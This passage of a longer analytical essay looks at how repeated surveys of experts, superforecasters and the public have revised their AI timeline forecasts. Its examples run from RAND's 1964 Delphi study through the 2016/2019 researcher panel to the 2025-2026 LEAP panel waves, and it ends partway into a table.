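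The pull toward the typical answer is uneven when people answer in years from now and a few give very large numbers. If the typical answer is 40 years and the reliability is 0.7 on a logarithmic scale, someone who first says 200 years will typically say about 123 the second time, and someone who first says 8 will typically say about 13. The first person moves 77 years earlier and the second only 5 years later, although 200 is five times the typical answer and 8 is one fifth of it. An analyst who selects the largest revisions will therefore find mainly people who started with very long timelines.

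### The rounds of a Delphi survey

Experts in a Delphi survey see a summary without names between rounds (Dalkey, *Experiments in Group Prediction*, 1968). The organizers take the average of the last round's estimates as the group's judgment (Rowe and Wright, *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, 2001).

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes an early and very broad example from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, and returned an average of 14.5 completed questionnaires per round.

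In the first round of the scientific panel, for example, the experts listed inventions and breakthroughs that the world urgently needed and that seemed feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer combined these into 49 milestones. In the second round, the experts gave the probability that each milestone would arrive in various periods, and the organizers used these probabilities to estimate each person's median year. They then calculated the median of those years and the quartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers.

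The organizers found reasonable agreement on ten milestones. In the third round, they announced the consensus on these and invited anyone who strongly disagreed to explain why. They chose 17 of the other 39 milestones for further questioning, showed the experts how far the group agreed, and asked for new dates. Experts whose dates fell outside a stated range had to give a reason. The fourth-round questionnaire included the majority's view and the minority's reasons for milestones still in dispute.

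The table shows three milestones, the last of them from the automation panel, with the quartile range in brackets.

| Milestone | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control over heredity | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Wide use of drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | Different milestone | 1995 (1985–2025) | 1990 (1984–2000) |

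In the first of two revisions, the median forecast for heredity shifted later by seven years, and in the second it did not change. Over the same two revisions, the median for personality drugs shifted earlier by 67 years. Disagreement narrowed in both cases, so the experts' answers could converge whether their median moved earlier, later or not at all.

The machine-intelligence question is an early example of a repeated AI timeline that is hard to interpret. It was originally about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on Earth. Gordon and Helmer found this too ambiguous and replaced it with a question about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. In the last round, they added that "comprehends" meant only being able to respond to printed questions. The median then moved five years earlier, but the clarification may have made the milestone seem easier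 to some panelists.

The other two milestones also changed. By the last round, "control over heredity" had become the feasibility of correcting some hereditary defects, whether or not society accepted it. Some panel members left and others joined. Gordon and Helmer were unsure whether feedback had caused the shifts in the medians, and suggested that clearer wording might explain some of the convergence. They also noted that two months between rounds was long enough for some opinions to change with time.

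### Convergence and a change of direction

Across all the repeated questions in four of the panels, the final quartile range was typically five-eighths as wide as the first. The ratio was 0.60 for science, 0.61 for weapons, 0.63 for space and 0.73 for automation. In Dalkey's account of the RAND experiments, a wide initial spread also usually narrowed with every round.

In the science panel, Gordon and Helmer mostly repeated questions on which the experts had disagreed. With about 15 people answering, some of those questions will have had a wide spread partly by chance, and their spread would probably have narrowed on a second asking even without feedback. If Gordon and Helmer had repeated a fixed set of questions, regression to the mean would not by itself have narrowed the whole panel's spread, because some people would have moved outwards as others moved in. They had no comparison panel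 to show how much the spread would have narrowed without feedback.

The spread can also narrow because the median date is closer. Gordon and Helmer found that the quartile range was on average about as long as the time left until the median date. For a milestone with a median of 2000, the quartiles were typically around 1988 and 2024. A panel that moves its median much earlier will therefore tend to have a narrower range in years, even if its members disagree just as much in proportion to the time left.

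For the personality drugs, for example, the quartile range shrank from 66 years to 20, but the median also fell, from 86 years after 1964 to 19. The disagreement therefore did not shrink relative to how far away the experts expected the drugs to be. For heredity, the range fell from 51 years to 20 even though the median moved later, which is clearer evidence that the experts moved towards each other.

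Experts' answers can move closer together without changing the median. For example, five imaginary experts first answer 2030, 2040, 2050, 2070 and 2100. After seeing that the median is 2050, they each move halfway towards it, giving 2040, 2045, 2050, 2060 and 2075. The gap between the earliest and latest dates has halved, but the median is still 2050. If all five had instead moved ten years earlier, the median would have become 2040 and the gap would have stayed the same.

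Convergence can still look like a general shift toward earlier or later dates if the analyst uses the average. In the example, the average moves from 2058 to 2054 although the median stays at 2050, because the latest answers were furthest from the median and moved the most. AI surveys usually contain some very late dates, so feedback could make their average earlier even if as many people moved later as earlier. A report on a Delphi survey should therefore give the number of people who moved each way, as well as the new median and spread.

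Gordon and Helmer report how individual members of their panel on preventing war changed their estimates. In June 1963 and again in January 1964, they asked the panel for the probability of another major war within ten years. The median was 10% both times, which concealed a decline among the people who answered both questionnaires. None of them raised their probability, and the median reduction was a fifth of the original value, equivalent to a fall from 10% to 8%. If the estimates had only converged, some of the low ones would have risen as the high ones fell. The reductions look more like a shared response to the events of those seven months, which is how Gordon and Helmer interpreted them.

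### Who moves, and does the group improve?

Agreement helps someone who relies on the group's date only if it makes that date more accurate. In the five-expert example, everyone moved the same fraction of the way to the median, so the median did not change. Feedback can improve the median only if people with worse answers move further than people with better ones, or if the experts exchange reasons that change the whole group's view.

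*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports RAND experiments from 1968 in which anonymous feedback tended to make group estimates more accurate. How much people changed their answers depended on how far those answers were from the group's median and from the truth. Conformity alone could explain the pull towards the median. The effect of distance from the truth suggests that people who knew less were more willing to change their answers, which is how a group's median can improve even if nobody learns a new fact.

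Later reviews mostly favour Delphi over simpler methods. In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright compared the results of published experiments. Some tested Delphi against statistical groups, in which researchers combine members' separate answers without any exchange between members. Delphi groups did better in 12 studies, worse in two and tied in two. Against groups that discussed the question freely, they did better in five studies, worse in one and tied in two. Delphi did not consistently beat other structured procedures.

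These counts show how often Delphi won but not by how much. Rowe and Wright also warn that the typical laboratory version differs from the original method in important ways, which makes the findings hard to generalize. In an earlier paper, Rowe and Wright (1996) blamed conflicting results on researchers who asked whether Delphi was good or bad without examining the conditions of its use. They proposed instead to study how individual panelists change their judgments. For an AI timeline, the important condition is whether some panelists have better evidence about the arrival date that the others can recognize as better. If all of them share a mistaken assumption, feedback can make them more certain of a wrong date.

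### A four-stage tournament on AI and other risks

A more recent exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, gave forecasters stronger reasons to argue. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in 2022, and 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about possible catastrophes over four months. The organizers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants went through four stages of deliberation, according to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute. They worked in teams, and each team summarized the main arguments behind its members' estimates.

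For one question, 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts estimated when a single AI system would meet four conditions: passing a demanding two-hour Turing test, answering questions across many fields, solving interview-level programming problems, and quickly learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. By the end, the superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046.

Hadshar gives these final dates but not the dates from each stage, so they do not show how far the forecasters moved or in which direction. After months of argument, the two groups were 14 years apart. They disagreed on most of the tournament's questions, and most of all on those about AI. People who hear each other's reasons at length therefore do not always converge as Gordon and Helmer saw, although superforecasters and experts may have started further apart than the members of a single RAND panel.

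Even with the dates from every stage, the effect of the discussions would be difficult to isolate. Forecasters could update until October 31, 2022, and their teams were following the news. Several teams cited impressive new language and image models. Some also cited other people's forecasts, including a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus whose median had shifted to a date six years sooner during 2022. A forecaster who switched to an earlier date during the tournament could have been responding to a teammate, a new model or an outside forecast.

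In its summary, one team also mistook the passage of time for a revision. The team wrote that the timeline in AI Impacts' survey had shortened by about eight years, from 45 years remaining in 2016 to 37 in 2022. But its own figures put the median year at 2061 in the first survey and 2059 in the second, so the forecast had moved only two years earlier. The other six years were the time between the surveys.

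Between November 2022 and February 2023, after the tournament, the organizers sent participants a survey that repeated a question about whether world economic output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, which some people use as a sign of transformative AI. The superforecasters' median probability was 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey. The experts' median fell from 16.9% to 10%, but only 10 of the 58 experts who answered the question in the survey had also answered it in the tournament. The fall may therefore reflect the answers of the other 48 experts rather than a change of mind among those 10.

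## AI researchers asked in 2016 and again in 2019

A matched panel avoids that ambiguity because it contains only people who answered both times. Zhang and colleagues formed one in 2019, and they knew of no earlier study that had asked the same people twice to forecast AI progress. They wrote to all 352 researchers who had answered the 2016 survey, and 84 replied. After exclusions, the team could match 49 researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to their own forecasts from 2016. The typical gap between the two forecasts was 3.35 years.

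In 2019 the panel answered the same HLMI question as in 2016, with the same definition, the same instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the same periods of 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person also answered in the same framing as before, so a change of wording can't explain a change in these answers.

### The group's date moved 14 years later

Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers and pooled the curves with their median-parameters method. The pooled forecast moved later at every probability level, and the more distant dates moved the most.

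| Pooled forecast of the 49 researchers | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which HLMI is 10% likely | 2037 | 2042 |
| Year by which HLMI is 50% likely | 2062 | 2076 |
| Year by which HLMI is 90% likely | 2105 | 2134 |
| Probability of HLMI by 2040 | 15% | 8% |
| Probability of HLMI by 2060 | 47% | 31% |

The forecast date moved 14 years later in the 3.35 years between surveys, a slip rate of about 4.2. Respondents to the second survey therefore placed the milestone almost 11 years further away than respondents to the first had.

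People who were new to the survey in 2019 gave a median year of 2060, close to the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues calculated for everyone who answered in 2016. But the new respondents were dating human-level machine intelligence, an easier milestone that should arrive sooner than the high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2016 question. They would probably have given a date later than 2060 for HLMI, so forecasts may have moved later by an unknown amount despite the similar medians.

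Zhang and colleagues used randomization tests to check whether chance could have produced the panel's shift. These tests shuffle the labels "2016" and "2019" many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that show a gap at least as large as the real one, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. One test measured the area between the two pooled curves from 2019 to 2080, an average gap of about 11 percentage points, and gave a p-value of 0.10. Another used the largest vertical gap, 19 points at around 2075, and gave 0.11. A version that looked for a gap in only one direction gave 0.06.

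These results are not statistically significant, but they aren't evidence that nothing changed, because a test with 49 people could miss even a real shift of 14 years.

### How much of the move is elapsed time?

A consistent forecaster's median drifts later as uneventful years pass, but in this case the drift should have been tiny. The panel's pooled curve from 2016 gave only a 0.6% chance of HLMI by 2025, so the chance of it arriving before the second survey was smaller still. Take 0.6% as an upper limit. The probability of reaching the second survey without HLMI is then at least 0.994, and the new median m′ satisfies

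S(m′) = 0.994 ÷ 2 = 0.497.

The new median is therefore the year in which the old curve reaches 50.3% instead of 50%. That curve rises from 47.0% to 54.6% between 2060 and 2065, or about 1.5 points a year, so the extra 0.3 points take about 0.2 years. Elapsed time justifies moving the median by at most about 0.2 years, but the panel moved it by 14 years.

The same check can be made for a fixed date. The panel's probability of HLMI by 2060 fell from 47.0% to 31%. Learning only that HLMI hadn't arrived yet should have lowered it to no less than 46.7%.

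The pooled curve may understate the early probabilities, because it gives little weight to the few people who expected HLMI soon. A more generous calculation instead uses the average answers in the fixed-years framing, where respondents in 2016 gave an average of 9% for the first ten years. Spread evenly, that is about 3% over 3.35 years. Removing that 3% moves the median to where the old average curve reaches 51.5%. The curve rose by about one point a year between the 20-year and 40-year answers, and if it kept that slope, the median would move by about a year and a half, still only a tenth of the observed shift.

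Habit could explain somewhat more of the shift. If everyone had given the same number of years as in 2016, counted from the new survey date, the median year would have moved 3.35 years later. That leaves more than ten years for noise, news and further thought to explain.

### The two framings moved differently

Most of the evidence for a shift to later timelines comes from the 22 people given the fixed-years framing. The answers of the 27 given the fixed-probabilities framing show no clear change. The table gives the median answers, with the medians for the whole 2016 sample in the last column for comparison, from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

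| Question | Panel in 2016 | Panel in 2019 | Everyone in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability within 10 years | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Probability within 20 years | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| Probability within 40 years | 22% | 10% | 30% |
| Years until 10% likely | 17 | 20 | 15 |
| Years until 50% likely | 47 | 40 | 40 |
| Years until 90% likely | 97 | 100 | 100 |

In the fixed-years framing, the typical probability of HLMI within 40 years fell by more than half. Beliefs probably changed by more than this drop, because "within 40 years" meant by 2056 in the first survey and by 2059 in the second. A person whose dates had not changed should have given a slightly higher probability the second time.

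In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median wait for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40. Counted from the date of each survey, that puts the forecast date about 3.7 years earlier, a slip rate of −1.1. But the waits for a 10% and a 90% chance each grew by three years, which puts those dates more than six years later. The median of 27 answers is the 14th in order of size, and people tend to give round numbers, so one or two changed answers can move it by several years.

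Zhang and colleagues tested each framing separately with a clustered Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks the changes by size, ignoring their direction, and checks whether the larger ranks belong mostly to increases or to decreases. The clustered version accounts for each person having given three related answers. The p-value was 0.026 for fixed years and 0.86 for fixed probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues describe their corresponding test for other milestones as an analysis of the raw answers. If they did the same here, the test compares waits, not calendar dates, so the p-value of 0.86 is compatible with a slip rate of 1. The test statistic is very slightly in the direction of longer waits, although the median wait for a 50% chance was shorter.

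Regression to the mean may have helped to shorten that wait. In 2016, the returning members had a typical wait of 47 years, compared with 40 for the whole sample. If part of that gap was noise, their second answers should have moved back towards 40, as they did. The fixed-years result is more striking because regression to the mean would tend to raise the probability the second time. Returning members in that framing had started with a 40-year probability of 22%, below the whole sample's 30%, and it fell further.

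However, the fixed-years answers give little direct information about a median year. Most of these people gave much less than 50% for even the longest period, so their median depends on how the fitted curve continues beyond that period. For example, a gamma curve through the typical answers for 20 and 40 years reaches 50% after about 95 years with the 2016 figures and after about 170 years with the 2019 figures. A 12-point drop in a stated probability therefore delays the median by about 75 years. The median-parameters method reduces such jumps, but the panel's 14-year move still depends partly on sections of the curves that no question covered, so the fall in the stated probabilities is firmer evidence than the year 2076.

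### How strong is the evidence?

Running several tests makes it more likely that one will produce a low p-value by luck. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their randomization tests for this with Holm's correction, which holds the lowest p-value to a stricter standard. Correcting for the two framings alone raises the p-value from 0.026 to 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Including the panel's milestone answers as a third test raises it to 0.077.

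The difference between the framings is also uncertain. The same underlying change can easily produce a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other. A rough comparison of the two test statistics, allowing for the noise in both, gives a p-value of about 0.15. The fixed-years respondents may have revised more by chance, since nobody has offered a tested reason why the framing should affect how much people revise.

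Extreme answers make the averages useless in the fixed-probabilities framing. The average wait for a 50% chance fell from 453 years to 125, and the average wait for a 90% chance fell from 11,315 years to 625. But half of the group gave 97 years or less for a 90% chance in 2016, so at least one person must have answered more than 23,000 years to bring the average above 11,000. The fall in the average may reflect little more than one or two people lowering an enormous answer, rather than the group becoming far more optimistic. The signed-rank test avoids this problem because it ranks the changes by size, and the median-parameters method avoids it by giving people with extreme answers no more weight than anyone else.

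Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the 49 moved earlier and how many moved later. Those counts would be easy to interpret, and neither extreme answers nor the choice of pooling method would affect them. If at least 32 of the 49 had moved in the same direction, a sign test, which treats each person's change as a coin toss, would have found a significant shift. Among the 22 in the fixed-years framing, the threshold would have been 17. The medians can't replace these counts, because a group's median can move one way while most of its members move the other.

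On this evidence, the 49 researchers probably did not move their HLMI dates much earlier between 2016 and 2019. It is less clear whether they moved them later, and even less clear by how much.

### The same people on nearer milestones

The panel also forecast when AI would reach narrower milestones, such as folding laundry as well as a shop assistant or writing a bestselling novel. Zhang and colleagues asked people again about milestones they had dated in 2016, and 41 panelists gave forecasts that the team could compare. The fixed-probabilities framing produced 58 pairs of answers, each from one person about one milestone in both years. The predicted waits were longer in 2019 (p = 0.04).

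The milestone question, unlike the HLMI question, changed between the two surveys. The 2016 version was about when a milestone would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could reach it within a year if it chose to. The 2019 version was about when someone would have achieved the milestone and made it public, so that outsiders could tell whether the forecast had come true. A researcher might believe that a lab could build a laundry-folding robot by 2025, but that nobody will demonstrate one until 2028. That person would give a later date in 2019 without having changed their mind.

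The new wording can only push dates later, because a milestone must be feasible before anyone can achieve it. A shift to earlier dates is therefore good evidence of a changed belief, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but a shift to later ones may come from the wording alone. A member of the 2019 team, commenting on a post by Grace (2022) about a later survey, wrote that the panel had received exactly the same questions as in 2016, including those on milestones. This is true of the HLMI question, but the paper describes the new milestone wording and reports that the fixed periods also changed.

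The results for single milestones don't help much because none had more than ten pairs of forecasts, and one had only a single pair. With the median-parameters method, 10 of the 18 median years moved later and 8 moved earlier. With averaged probabilities, 12 moved later and 6 moved earlier. For one milestone, in which an AI system works out the equations that govern a virtual world, the pooled date from five people moved 12 years earlier by the first method and 22 years later by the second. A randomization test across all the milestones found no significant change (p = 0.68).

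In 2016, one panelist gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, within 200 years. In 2019, the same panelist said 5 years. The first answer may have been a typo or a misreading, or the panelist may have changed their mind. An average over one or two people would not cancel out either effect.

Zhang and colleagues did not test the milestone answers in the fixed-years framing, because they replaced the periods of 10, 20 and 50 years with 1, 5 and 10. But both surveys asked about ten years, and the published averages can be compared for 30 pairs. The average probability of reaching a milestone within ten years rose from 42% to 54%. Some of that rise is automatic, because the ten years ended more than three years later in the second survey. A straight line between the 10-year and 20-year answers from 2016 suggests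 that people with unchanged dates would have said about 48%. The remaining six points are a move towards earlier dates, despite the more demanding wording.

That comparison is also flawed, because ten years was the shortest period offered in 2016 and the longest in 2019, and people may give a higher probability to whichever period comes last in a list. Still, for the nearer milestones, people in the fixed-years framing leaned earlier and those in the fixed-probabilities framing leaned later, which is the reverse of the pattern for HLMI. So it is unlikely that either framing makes people revise in a particular direction.

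Other researchers who answered the new milestone questions in 2019 gave earlier dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of the 18 milestones. They saw the same changed wording as the panel, so the wording can't explain why the panel's dates did not move the same way. The difference could come from changes in who was publishing in the field by 2019, or from chance, since the panel was very small.

Among the new respondents, Zhang and colleagues found almost no relationship between a person's HLMI date and their dates for these milestones, based on 782 milestone forecasts from 266 people (p = 0.70 in one model and 0.79 in another). People's views on the next few years of AI seem to be largely separate from their views on when HLMI will arrive, so the milestone answers are weak evidence about HLMI in either direction.

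### Who came back

The panel was self-selected in both rounds. Grace and colleagues report that the survey team wrote to 1,634 authors in 2016 and 352 replied, or about 21%. The 49 with matched HLMI forecasts are 14% of the 2016 respondents and 3% of those invited.

Zhang and colleagues compared the people who answered again with those who didn't, using gender, citations, the year they began their doctorate and where they took their first degree. The one clear regional difference was that 14% of those who answered again had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't. When the team considered all the characteristics together, none significantly predicted who would answer again.

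Losing respondents educated in Asia probably made the panel's dates later than the field's. In the 2016 survey, researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in about 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in about 74, according to AI Impacts. This is consistent with the panel's slightly later 2016 forecast, 2062 compared with 2058 for the whole sample. But it can't explain a change between surveys, because the same 49 people gave both the 2016 and 2019 forecasts. Dropout would distort the measured change only if the people who left would have revised their forecasts differently from those who stayed.

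Demographic checks can't rule out nonresponse bias. Researchers who had lost interest in distant forecasts, or had moved to jobs where colleagues discussed them constantly, might have been both less likely to reply and more likely to have changed their views. The direction of any such bias is unknown.

A third answer from the same people would help distinguish noise from learning more than further analysis of the first two would. If the lower probabilities in 2019 were mostly noise, the next answers should on average have risen again, apart from any response to news. AI Impacts contacted the earlier respondents again in 2022 for another matched panel, alongside the new sample in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). By then respondents had much more news to react to, including large language models far more capable than those of 2019, so even a third round could not have separated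 the two cleanly.

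## Experts, superforecasters and the public asked in 2025 and again in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and repeated a question for the first time in spring 2026, when it asked again about AI's impact by 2040. LEAP is much larger than the group of 49 researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2019, and it covers a shorter and more eventful period.

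### The panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for roughly monthly surveys, or waves, over three years, with five or six questions each. At least one of the first three waves was completed by 339 experts: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. To reach the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, the organizers invited highly cited authors, contributors to leading AI models and staff of policy institutes, and let invitees recommend others. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

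Experts earn about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. Panelists can also win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. In the first three waves, the typical expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the typical superforecaster 90.

LEAP panelists answer alone rather than through a Delphi process, partly because debate rarely settled disagreements in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. But they could have read the group's answers before answering again, because the institute published its first results in November 2025. Between the two surveys, they also received six other surveys about AI, with background material on each topic. Some revisions may therefore come from reading and thinking prompted by taking part in LEAP.

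### A scale for AI's impact

The repeated question uses the technological Richter scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver proposed in his book *On the Edge*. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the impact. LEAP uses the top six of the scale's ten levels.

| Level | Kind of technology | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Important within its category | A leading brand of windshield wipers |
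| 6 | Technology of the year | The videocassette recorder |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans |

Each panelist divides 100% among these levels to show how large they think AI's impact will be by the end of 2040. Analysts then calculate each panelist's average level. Someone who gives 50% to Level 7 and 50% to Level 9 has an average of 8, the same as someone who is certain of Level 8.

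The Forecasting Research Institute asked this in summer 2025 and again between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The table covers only people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Group | Average level in 2025 | Average level in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

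Most of the experts' rise seems to have come from the lower end of the scale. Among all experts who answered each time, matched or not, the probability of Level 9 or 10 rose only from 32% to 35%. But the share of matched experts who considered Level 8 the most likely grew from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often considered Level 7 the most likely in 2025 (38%) and Level 8 in 2026 (43%).

First choices can exaggerate a revision, because a tiny change in probabilities can switch them. If a person gives 41% to Level 7 and 39% to Level 8, and later reverses the two, their first choice changes but their average level rises by only 0.02.

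### Large moves in both directions

The averages changed modestly, but some participants' answers changed much more. Of the 264 participants, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than one level, and 11% (about 29) fell by more than one. A participant could rise by more than one level by, for example, moving over half of their total probability from Level 7 to Level 9.

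The large moves went in both directions and almost cancelled out. If each was 1.5 levels, together they raised the overall average by only 0.06. The rest of the increase must have come from the other 74%, who would have risen by about 0.2 levels on average. So the typical revision was a small rise.

Noise could explain many of the large moves. The 26% of panelists who moved by more than one level are about what a bell curve of individual changes with a standard deviation of 0.9 levels would produce. Noise alone would produce that spread if answers varied across panelists with a standard deviation of 1.2 levels and had a test-retest reliability of 0.7, or with a standard deviation of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.5. LEAP's reliability is unknown because the two answers were nine months apart, and news in between could have changed people's views. Some of the 69 people who made large moves probably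 did change their minds, but the counts don't show which ones.

The group averages are much steadier than individual answers. The panel had only 60 superforecasters in its first waves, so at least 204 of the 264 were experts. Because individual changes vary by 0.9 levels, noise would typically move the experts' average by about 0.06 and the superforecasters' by about 0.12. The two groups' averages rose by around three times those amounts, so the rises are unlikely to be chance. Regression to the mean can't explain them either, because it doesn't move a group's average.

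The evidence that superforecasters revised more than experts is weaker. Their rise was 0.19 levels larger, and on the same assumptions chance would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time. The difference of 0.32 levels between superforecasters and the public is harder to attribute to chance, if at least several hundred members of the public answered twice.

### Who answered twice

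The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third. Murphy and colleagues warn that further dropout could make changes of opinion harder to measure. Still, at most 399 experts and superforecasters answered in the first wave, so at least 66% of them answered again in 2026, compared with 14% in the panel surveyed in 2016 and 2019.

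In the worst case, 204 of 339 experts returned. If the 135 who did not return had kept their answers the same, the average rise for all experts would have been roughly 0.12 levels instead of 0.20. To cancel the rise completely, those 135 would have had to lower their answers by about 0.30 levels on average, which seems unlikely unless people left because they had lost faith in AI.

The experts who joined differed from those invited. In the first wave, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, compared with 14% of invitees. Only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to underrepresented groups to correct for this, which hardly changed the forecasts. This suggests that the imbalance had little effect on the 2025 forecasts, but it doesn't test whether underrepresented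 groups would have revised theirs differently.

The public sample is also unusual because the institute drew it mainly from people who had already taken part in its research projects lasting several weeks. It invited about 2,600 of them, then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people who had not studied beyond high school. Analysts weight the answers to match the US population by age, gender, race, income, education and party, but weighting can't make these people typical in how much thought they give to AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 1,022 of them completed the second survey, and the typical member of the public spent 29 minutes on each of the early waves. Other Americans probably follow AI less closely, so they may have revised even less.

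Lack of forecasting skill does not seem to explain why the public started with lower expectations. Murphy and colleagues had accuracy records from an earlier project for 832 of the public participants, and compared the more accurate half with the less accurate half on 68 forecasts about AI. The more accurate half expected less progress on 28% of the forecasts and more on 22%, with no significant difference on the rest.

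### Why a higher impact is not an earlier date

These revisions are easier to interpret than changes in a median year because the target date is fixed. A consistent forecaster's expected level for 2040 should not change on average, and nine months without a transformation of society should, if anything, lower it slightly. The rise therefore suggests that events or further thought led experts and superforecasters to expect faster progress.

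It could also have other causes. Some panelists may have decided that businesses will adopt AI faster, or that the same systems will matter more than they had thought. Others may have moved their date for human-level AI from 2070 to 2055 without much change in their view of 2040.

The rise of 0.20 levels also can't be converted into years, because the conversion depends on how fast people expect AI's impact to grow. The rise is equivalent to everything happening two years earlier if a person expects growth of one level every ten years, but six years earlier if they expect one level every 30 years. A survey would have to ask for the expected level at several dates to measure that rate.

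### The first AGI date

The eighth wave repeated the impact question and was the first to ask for a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI). LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that does better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged by the standards of 2025. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The date is not comparable with a date for HLMI because the definition leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost than human labor.

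Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they would expect this to happen, if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median probability of 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts also gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, if it happens before 2100.

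The 2050 date is conditional on arrival before 2100, so the experts' unconditional median year is later. If the chance of arrival before 2100 is 80%, an overall probability of 50% corresponds to a conditional probability of 62.5%, halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065. Interpolating linearly between those dates puts the unconditional median at about 2057. If a later survey asked for an unconditional date and got a median of 2057, that would not be a revision.

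LEAP does not appear to have repeated its AGI question as of early December 2026. The ninth wave, which the institute reports in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic decline. It also asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. The tenth wave, run in June and July 2026 and reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, asked what would happen to health, economic growth and life satisfaction if AI progress were slow or rapid. Those answers can't show whether panelists had come to think rapid progress more likely.

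Questions about nearer milestones may be more useful to repeat, because their outcomes will be known sooner. In the eighth wave, panelists also forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median forecasts were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

### Predicting the panel's own votes

In some of LEAP's questions, panelists predict what the panel itself will think. In one first-wave question, they read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and estimated what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute originally reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

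A blogger who writes as titotal pointed out that a share of future votes is not a probability. For example, suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. They expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The expected share is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

That is the best answer if the organizers score forecasts by squared error, as LEAP does, although the panelist's own probability is only 23%. If they scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes. A superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspects others did too.

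The institute corrected its report to describe the figure as a share of panelists. It defended this kind of question by saying that organizers need to score forecasts, and people in 2030 may disagree about how rapid progress has been. Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's leaders, added that predicting the group's view is useful even for a panelist who would choose "rapid" whatever happened. Karger also argued that the error didn't greatly affect the report's five main findings, because each rests on several pieces of evidence. According to titotal, that last point is fair, but one question can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel.

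The wording of the repeated impact question avoids this problem, because panelists give the probability of each level directly. The AGI question avoids only part of it. Panelists give a probability and a year instead of a share of votes, but the event they are forecasting is still that most panelists agree AGI has arrived. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 might answer 2045 because they think their colleagues will take five years to accept it. If they later decide that their colleagues will accept it sooner, their date will move earlier even though their view of AI has not changed.

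To fix the question about rapid progress, titotal proposed asking people for their own probability and, separately, how they expect the panel to vote. If LEAP did the same for AGI, it could still score the forecasts about the panel, and by asking again it could see which of the two beliefs had changed.

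## Repeated AI surveys with new respondents

The longest-running series of AI timeline surveys uses a new sample of researchers each time. The research group AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, each time contacting people who had recently published at leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the questions have stayed almost identical, apart from additions and small edits to some task descriptions. The latest report is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its main dates appear in Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and the earlier dates come from Grace and colleagues.

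| Survey | HLMI median year | HLMI slip rate since last survey | FAOL median year | FAOL slip rate since last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2016 | 2061 | – | 2136 | – |
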